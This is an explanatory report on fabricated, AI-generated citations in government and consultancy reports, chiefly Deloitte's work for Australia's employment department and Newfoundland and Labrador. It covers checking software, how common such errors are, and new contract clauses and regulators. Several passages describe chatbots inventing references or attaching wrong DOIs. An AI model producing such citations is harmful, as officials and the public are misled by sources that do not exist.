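Sixteen research assistants took about a month to resolve 2,530 citations that Xu and colleagues' software had flagged, checking each at least twice. About half were genuine scholarly works that the software had failed to match, and another fifth were websites and other non-academic sources. Confirming that a work does not exist takes longer than finding one that does, so five minutes is probably too short for suspicious citations.

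Software can look up hundreds of references quickly, but some of the available tools raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand, of which 33 had problems and 71 were sound:

| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
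| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

If RefChecker did as well on the US report as in the test, it would probably flag all seven false references, along with about 260 of the 515 others. An official would have to look up half the list by hand. HalluCiteChecker would find perhaps four of the seven and wrongly flag about 145 others. These estimates are rough, because the test used only three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 problem references. HalRef is also designed for papers in a particular conference's format.

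İlter got far fewer false alarms by reading the references from the authors' original files. Software confirmed 93% of them, and only 326 of the 9,281 needed checking by hand. At that rate, an official would have to check about 18 of the 522 references in the US report. The number would be higher because government reports cite more laws, web pages and internal documents that scholarly databases don't cover. But a department normally has the editable file before publication, and checking that would avoid the errors that come from reading PDFs.

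Software can also pass a fabricated reference. Nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter found combined parts of real publications, and two of these had the correct identifier of the work they distorted. Linardon and colleagues checked 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to fabricated citations and found that 21 led to unrelated articles. A program that only tests links would have accepted those 21, as well as Deloitte's false reference on respiratory therapists in Newfoundland. To catch such references, a program must also compare the title and authors on the linked page with those in the reference.

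Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real worked badly in 2025. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, with web search turned on. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The references came from the team's study of conference papers and may have been harder than usual. Models did much better with a tool that tests links. In an experiment by Rao and colleagues, three models used such a tool to correct their own answers, and the share of links confirmed as broken fell from between 5% and 16% to less than 1%. A weaker model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

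Looking up whether a source exists cannot show whether it supports the claim it is cited for. According to *MuninAI* (2026), Li and colleagues' CiteTracer framework treats these as separate questions. The five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested check only whether the source exists, so they would have accepted the antidepressant review that the US commission miscited, which is a real article.

Models have also long been weak at citing sources that support their claims. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, even the best systems in one older test gave citations that fully supported only about half of their answers. Newer models may be better at comparing a sentence with a source, but they would need the full text, and much research is behind paywalls. For now, a department that wants to know whether its sources support its claims needs a person to read them, at least for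 the most important claims.

### The reports nobody has checked

The known cases do not show how common fabricated citations are in government reports. To calculate a rate, someone would need to know how many reports governments published, how many were checked, and how thoroughly, but none of this information is available.

Outsiders found most of the cases, and they did not choose reports at random. Christopher Rudge worked in the field the Australian report covered, Sarah Martin worked at the same university as the Education Accord's co-chairs, and NOTUS chose a White House report that was already in the news. A routine report on drainage or procurement has fewer expert readers, so a false reference in it could easily go unnoticed.

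Discoveries also led to other discoveries. News24 checked South Africa's immigration white paper around the time it exposed fabricated citations in the draft AI policy, and The Independent reported on Newfoundland's health plan two months after the scandal over the Education Accord. The cluster of cases since May 2025 may therefore reflect more searching as well as more fabrication. The audits of academic papers suggest that fabrication increased in the same period, but they cannot show how much of the cluster this increase explains.

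The academic rates are a poor substitute for a count of false references in government reports. Zhao and colleagues argue that science is a best case because it has good indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review, so other fields may have more false references. But many official reports cite few academic works, or were written without using a chatbot for references, so their rate could be lower.

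A random sample would give a better answer. Researchers could draw 300 reports at random from all those a government published in a year and check every reference. If they found no fabrications, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that year's reports contained any. If they found some, they would have the first estimate of the rate that did not depend on which reports had attracted a suspicious reader.

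## Contract rules and regulators: what changed after the cases, and whether it would have caught the errors

After the scandals over Deloitte's reports, Australia's Department of Finance, the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, and Canada's federal procurement department began requiring suppliers to declare their use of AI in their contracts, though nobody knows how common fabricated citations are in government reports. These terms bind only outside suppliers. Officials seem to have drafted the American, South African and EU reports themselves, so similar terms would have made no difference there.

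### Terms that Australia already had

Australia's federal government had published suitable contract terms before Deloitte delivered its report. On 17 March 2025 it released model clauses for services in which the seller may use AI, according to *Legal update no. 327* from AGS, the government's own legal practice. The Digital Transformation Agency wrote the clauses with AGS's help. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), a law firm, lists the seller's four duties: to get the buyer's approval for the AI system and its purpose, check the output, keep records and avoid banned systems.

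The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired Deloitte almost three months earlier, but the two varied the contract in June 2025 and could have added the clauses then. They probably did not, since Rishniw did not mention a breach of an AI clause in the letter demanding the final instalment back, published in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*. Such a breach would have been a stronger argument than the ones Rishniw gave.

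The model clauses were optional. In an AI plan for the public service announced on 12 November 2025, the government promised to make all suppliers on two large panels declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. DEWR had hired Deloitte through one of these panels, the management advisory panel.

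The new terms appear in templates dated December 2025. The Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026), a briefing sent to the finance minister's office on 20 January, describes the duty to declare as already in force. The change therefore very probably took effect between mid-November and the end of December.

### Consent or a ban

Before an agency asks for quotes, it now has to either forbid the supplier to use any AI system or consent in principle. If it consents, the supplier has to complete a form from the Department of Finance's *Schedule 5* (2025), naming each system and stating its purpose, how much it will be used, what government data will go into it and what the safeguards are.

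The agency copies the parts it approves into the order, which is the contract for the job. The order template, the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), has eight AI clauses for suppliers with consent:

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| (a) | Defines an AI system broadly, as one that infers from its input how to generate output such as content or recommendations |
| (b) | Limits the supplier to the approved systems, purposes and extent of use |
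| (c) | Makes the supplier fully responsible for the work, whatever AI it or its own suppliers use |
| (d) | Obliges the supplier to check AI output to ensure that it is accurate and reliable |
| (e), (f) | Oblige the supplier to keep detailed records of the systems, their use and their data, and to hand them over promptly on request |
| (g), (h) | Ban certain systems, including DeepSeek's, and let the agency terminate the contract at once if the supplier uses one or fails to report and remove it |

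It is unclear how far agencies can avoid these terms. A note at the top of both templates says agencies do not have to use them, but the Department of Finance's *Guide to Purchasing Services* (2026) says buyers may use only templates developed for the panel. An agency that wrote its own order could presumably leave out the AI clauses, but this would go against the guide.

Officials also have a reason to choose consent over a ban. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. In DEWR's case, a ban would have ruled out the computer code analysis the department wanted.

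The same two options appear in the Department of Finance's *Professional Contracting Services* (2026), a template from June for hiring individual contractors. For purchases outside the panels, the department planned to amend its standard contracts by the end of March 2026 to make clear that consultants remain fully responsible for their work even if they use generative AI.

### Newfoundland and Labrador's declaration form

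Newfoundland and Labrador acted faster. Its Public Procurement Agency added provisions on AI risk to its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the first story about Deloitte's health plan. Revised bidding documents followed on 15 January 2026, according to The Independent.

Bidders must now declare and describe "all intended or potential uses" of AI on a separate form. They also accept that the province may assess AI-related risks at any point before or after awarding the contract, with any tools it thinks necessary. If the province asks, they must immediately restrict or disable AI functions in what they deliver. Barry Petten, the minister responsible for procurement, said the province could also approve, deny or modify a supplier's use of AI, and audit it.

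Some of these terms suit software better than reports. A province can have a chatbot switched off in a system it has bought, but that does nothing about a false reference in a finished report. The template also gives privacy, security and "operational implications" as the reasons for requiring a declaration, but not accuracy, although false citations had prompted the change.

If the false references in the Education Accord arose inside the government, as its co-chairs suspect, the terms would not have prevented them. The province's Office of the Chief Information Officer has been leading a separate review of how the government itself uses AI.

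Few other provinces had comparable rules in March 2026, when The Canadian Press asked them all. Alberta required companies to be able to explain their use of AI and to keep records in case of an audit. Saskatchewan, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick had rules for technology contracts, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had none.

### The federal contract with Deloitte

In September 2025, the month after the Australian errors became public, the federal department Employment and Social Development Canada hired Deloitte for advice on AI. It agreed to pay up to C$1.1 million for a "streamlined and reusable process" for developing and deploying AI, according to paNOW's *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025).

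The department defended the contract in December, after Deloitte's Canadian firm admitted using AI for citations in the Newfoundland health plan. It said its contracts for reports include conditions on the use of AI, and promised "appropriate action" if Deloitte broke the terms of this one. It did not say what the conditions are, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover citations or require the firm to check anything.

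The federal procurement department had meanwhile begun requiring suppliers to declare any use of AI in advance, which it described as a way to ensure quality and value for money. A declaration can help with that only if an official reads it and acts differently as a result.

### Would the approval rule have stopped the citation work?

The Australian case is a good test of these rules because Deloitte asked for consent to use AI to analyse code, but not to complete the citations or shorten a court summary.

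Under the new clause (b), Deloitte's two unapproved uses of AI would clearly have breached the contract. Approval to use ChatGPT on code would not have covered using it on footnotes, and the definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the firm's in-house chatbot. The clause has no exception for minor or clerical uses.

But even a clear breach can be hard to detect. DEWR learned of the citation work only after a newspaper had found the errors. The clause would have prevented the errors only if someone on Deloitte's team had remembered the approved list and recognised that tidying footnotes was outside it. The team had already failed to follow an internal policy on telling clients about AI. They might have taken a contract term more seriously, since breaking it could cost the firm money, but they would still have had to see the task as a use of AI that mattered.

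The timing of the declaration makes this harder, because suppliers declare their plans when they quote, and Deloitte's staff turned to the citations about six months after DEWR hired the firm. The AI clauses contain no procedure for adding a use later, so adding one would presumably have meant amending the order. In the last days before a deadline, staff who thought of the task as formatting would have been tempted to skip the amendment. Newfoundland's wording is better here, because a firm asked for "potential" uses might have listed citations from the start.

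If Deloitte had asked for approval, a DEWR official would have seen a harmless-sounding request to complete and format citations according to a style guide. The official who found broken links in the July draft described them as formatting issues, and might well have approved the request without asking for a check. Disclosure would have helped only if it led a more cautious official to use the form's section on safeguards to ask who would compare the finished citations with the sources.

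Declarations made in advance can also miss tools that become available later. Newfoundland invited bids for its health plan before ChatGPT existed, so an honest bidder would probably have declared nothing. The province would have needed its new right to ask again during the contract.

### A duty to check that the firm already had

Deloitte's staff already had instructions to check AI output against source materials. The firm first told Finance that staff had followed these instructions but missed some errors, then conceded in a later apology that they had not followed the proper process. In either case, the existing requirement to check did not prevent the errors.

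Clause (d) would have turned that internal duty into one owed to the client. It also sets a demanding standard, because the checks are meant to ensure that the output is accurate. A supplier whose report cited a non-existent book could hardly claim to have met that standard by skimming the reference list.

However, the clause does not say what a check must involve. A supplier does not have to open every source, record who did so or give the agency any proof. A link test like DEWR's would arguably count as quality assurance, but it would have missed the invented books because they had no links. Before publication, DEWR would still have had a finished report and no evidence that anyone had looked up the references, as in July 2025.

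The duty also applies only to AI output, so a manager might see no need for the check if an employee denied or forgot using a chatbot. A requirement to verify every citation, however the supplier produced it, would avoid the argument over what counts as AI and also catch human mistakes.

### What records would have shown

Records would have been most useful after the errors came to light, since it is still unclear whether the false details came from the chatbot or were already in the text that staff gave it. Clause (e) covers "any data collected, processed and stored" by the AI system, which should include both its input and its output. With these, DEWR could have worked out in an afternoon where each false reference came from.

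But DEWR would have had to ask for the records, and its first emails to Deloitte about the errors did not mention AI. Staff who did not think of a task as using AI would also have been unlikely to record it.

The model clauses of March 2025 had another weakness. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, points out that the duty to provide records applies only while the seller is using AI to deliver the services. Deloitte delivered its report on 4 July, so the duty might have lapsed before the newspaper's questions arrived on 22 August. Finance's clauses do not contain that limit, but they do not specify how long a supplier must keep the records.

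Newfoundland's right of audit also helps only if someone has a reason to use it. Any DEWR official could have searched a library catalogue or emailed Lisa Burton Crawford and discovered that she had not written the book attributed to her. Neither check required a special right.

### Paying on delivery, or after a check

DEWR's contract already made the final payment conditional on a report that met professional quality standards. The department still paid for and published the report, but the condition gave Rishniw a basis for demanding that payment back.

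Finance encourages agencies to link payments to milestones. To catch false citations, the last milestone would have to include evidence, such as a copy of the cited page for each source. Deloitte's team would have discovered that a cited book did not exist when they tried to copy the page, before DEWR published the report or paid the final instalment.

An agency could also hold back the last instalment for a fixed period after delivery. The newspaper contacted DEWR 49 days after Deloitte delivered the report, so a two-month delay would have been long enough. In Newfoundland, outsiders found the errors eight months after the province had paid in full, and few suppliers would accept a wait that long. A delay also leaves the checking to journalists and academics, who may never read the report.

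### Who enforces the Australian terms

Under Finance's user guide, the agency that bought the report should first try to resolve a problem with the supplier, and report it to Finance only if that fails. Finance then works with the supplier, and can suspend it or remove it from the panel for breaking the panel's terms. A suspended firm cannot receive new orders through the panel. For a large consultancy, that would be a much heavier penalty than losing one instalment.

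This procedure depends on the agency noticing the problem and wanting to report it. DEWR had published the report and was defending its findings, so it had some reason to correct the errors quietly. Finance learned of them from the media.

The AI clauses also give an agency an express right to terminate immediately if a supplier uses a banned system, but not if it uses a permitted system without approval or fails to check the output. For those breaches, the agency has to rely on the general terms of the panel agreement. The difference is understandable, because the ban on DeepSeek follows a government security direction, but Deloitte's errors came from tools based on OpenAI's models. Termination would have been of little use anyway once the firm had finished the work.

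Suppliers also help decide how serious their own failures are. Under the panel agreement, a "Significant Event" requires a material adverse impact. In the letter published as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*, Deloitte argued that neither the errors nor the press coverage had, or could have, such an impact. Finance did not have to accept that view, but the released letter does not show what the department decided.

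### The review of Deloitte's supplier status

On 27 October 2025, Finance asked Deloitte whether the people investigating the errors were independent of the project team, whether other clients had raised similar concerns, and how the firm knew its other work was free of such errors. It also wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*.

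By 3 December the department was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier, Rishniw told senators (Bloomberg Law, *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse*, 2025). It was also considering whether the firm had breached the Supplier Code of Conduct, which sets minimum standards of ethics and accountability for government contractors. That inquiry covered Deloitte's behaviour since the errors were discovered, so it could include the firm's incorrect statement that it had told DEWR that AI caused them.

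As far as the public record shows, Finance had not announced the outcome of either inquiry by December 2026. DEWR had said it might seek further repayments if Deloitte had breached the code.

The government's regular reporting might not reveal a breach. Twice a year the finance minister gives the Senate a report that lists large consultancy contracts and notes any recorded breach of the code. An early 2026 briefing in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/191* counts three such reports and no breaches. But the reports cover only contracts of A$2 million or more, and Deloitte's was worth less than a quarter of that.

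### The accounting regulator and the two Deloittes

Chris Bruce, who lives in the Codroy Valley in Newfoundland and Labrador, complained to the province's accounting regulator on 28 November 2025, six days after the first story about the health plan. He argued that the firm had used AI in bad faith and was "trying to sell a particular path" instead of looking for the best answer to the staffing crisis. He also objected to the order of work, saying researchers should read the literature before they draw conclusions.

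Chartered Professional Accountants of Newfoundland and Labrador (CPA NL) at first decided to investigate. It could suspend or restrict a registered firm's licence, send the case to a disciplinary panel, or issue a caution, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*.

On 28 May 2026 Trevor McCormick, who chairs CPA NL's complaints committee, wrote to Bruce that it had no jurisdiction. The province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., which is not registered with CPA NL. The registered firm, Deloitte LLP, was not a party to the contract and, according to McCormick, "had no involvement in the report". The work was management consulting, which the law does not reserve for accountants, and none of the regulator's members or students had helped write the report. The committee therefore did not consider whether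 the false citations amounted to misconduct.

Bruce told Brake that consultants were using the good name of Deloitte's accountants to sell lower-quality work, which he called "reputational laundering". The report carried the Deloitte brand throughout, he said, and only the small print on the last page identified the company that had produced it. He sees operating where there is less regulation as part of the business model of modern consulting firms.

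Ryan Stack, an accounting professor at Acadia University, partly supported this. He explained that governments regulate auditing because investors need to trust a company's accounts, and that consulting lacks the same direct oversight. The consulting arm still benefits from the audit arm's reputation.

The regulator's reasoning seems sound, given the facts in its letter. A body that licenses accountants can't discipline a company it has not licensed over work that anyone may sell. Bruce's complaint is really about the law and about a brand that hides the difference between the two companies. A buyer could partly address the problem by asking which legal entity will sign the contract and which professional rules apply to it. Registration would have given the public somewhere to complain afterwards, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone checked the references.

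The firm had no regulator, so the province could hold it to account mainly through their 2023 contract, which had no terms on AI.

### The case for disclosure, and what it leaves undone

Kaye Sklar of the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes open data on public contracts, argues that transparency about AI is "especially critical" when AI informs policy. In Accounting Times' *Deloitte AI debacle underscores need for government contract transparency* (2025), Sklar suggests that open contract data would let academics review consultants' reports and help officials learn from failures. In Australia, an academic found the errors only after publication. A published declaration of AI use could at least help such readers choose which reports to examine first.

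Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, says governments should assume that consultants use AI and state in the contract which uses are acceptable. This seems more realistic than waiting for consultants to admit it. If nearly every bidder declares AI use, the declaration alone no longer separates risky reports from safe ones, and only the details of the use are informative.

Disclosure can also count against a firm, because under Finance's template, officials comparing quotes may treat the proposed use of AI as a risk. That is sensible, but it gives bidders a reason to describe their plans as narrowly as possible or leave out uses that seem minor. An honest firm could lose work to one that uses the same tools but declares less.

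A more basic objection is that these rules assign blame without adding anyone to check the sources. Deloitte's Canadian firm accepted responsibility for its citations though no clause required it to. Clause (c) makes that responsibility explicit, and an official who reads it may feel even less need to check, because the contract gives the job to the supplier. The Australian report got through because officials assumed that checking was the supplier's job.

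The objection goes a little too far, because responsibility affects behaviour. A firm that expects to repay its fee or lose its place on a panel has a reason to pay someone to check the references. Clear terms also make it easier to recover money. But the incentive is weak if errors are unlikely to be found, and in these cases they were found only because a few outsiders happened to read closely.

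Robert Shepherd, who studies public management at Carleton University, told The Canadian Press that governments should also fact-check consultants' reports and make firms prove that they did the research themselves. Either step would add a check that a declaration lacks. Supplying every cited page would burden a small firm, and copyright or confidentiality would sometimes prevent it. A supplier could instead name the person who read each source and let officials ask to see a random selection of the sources.
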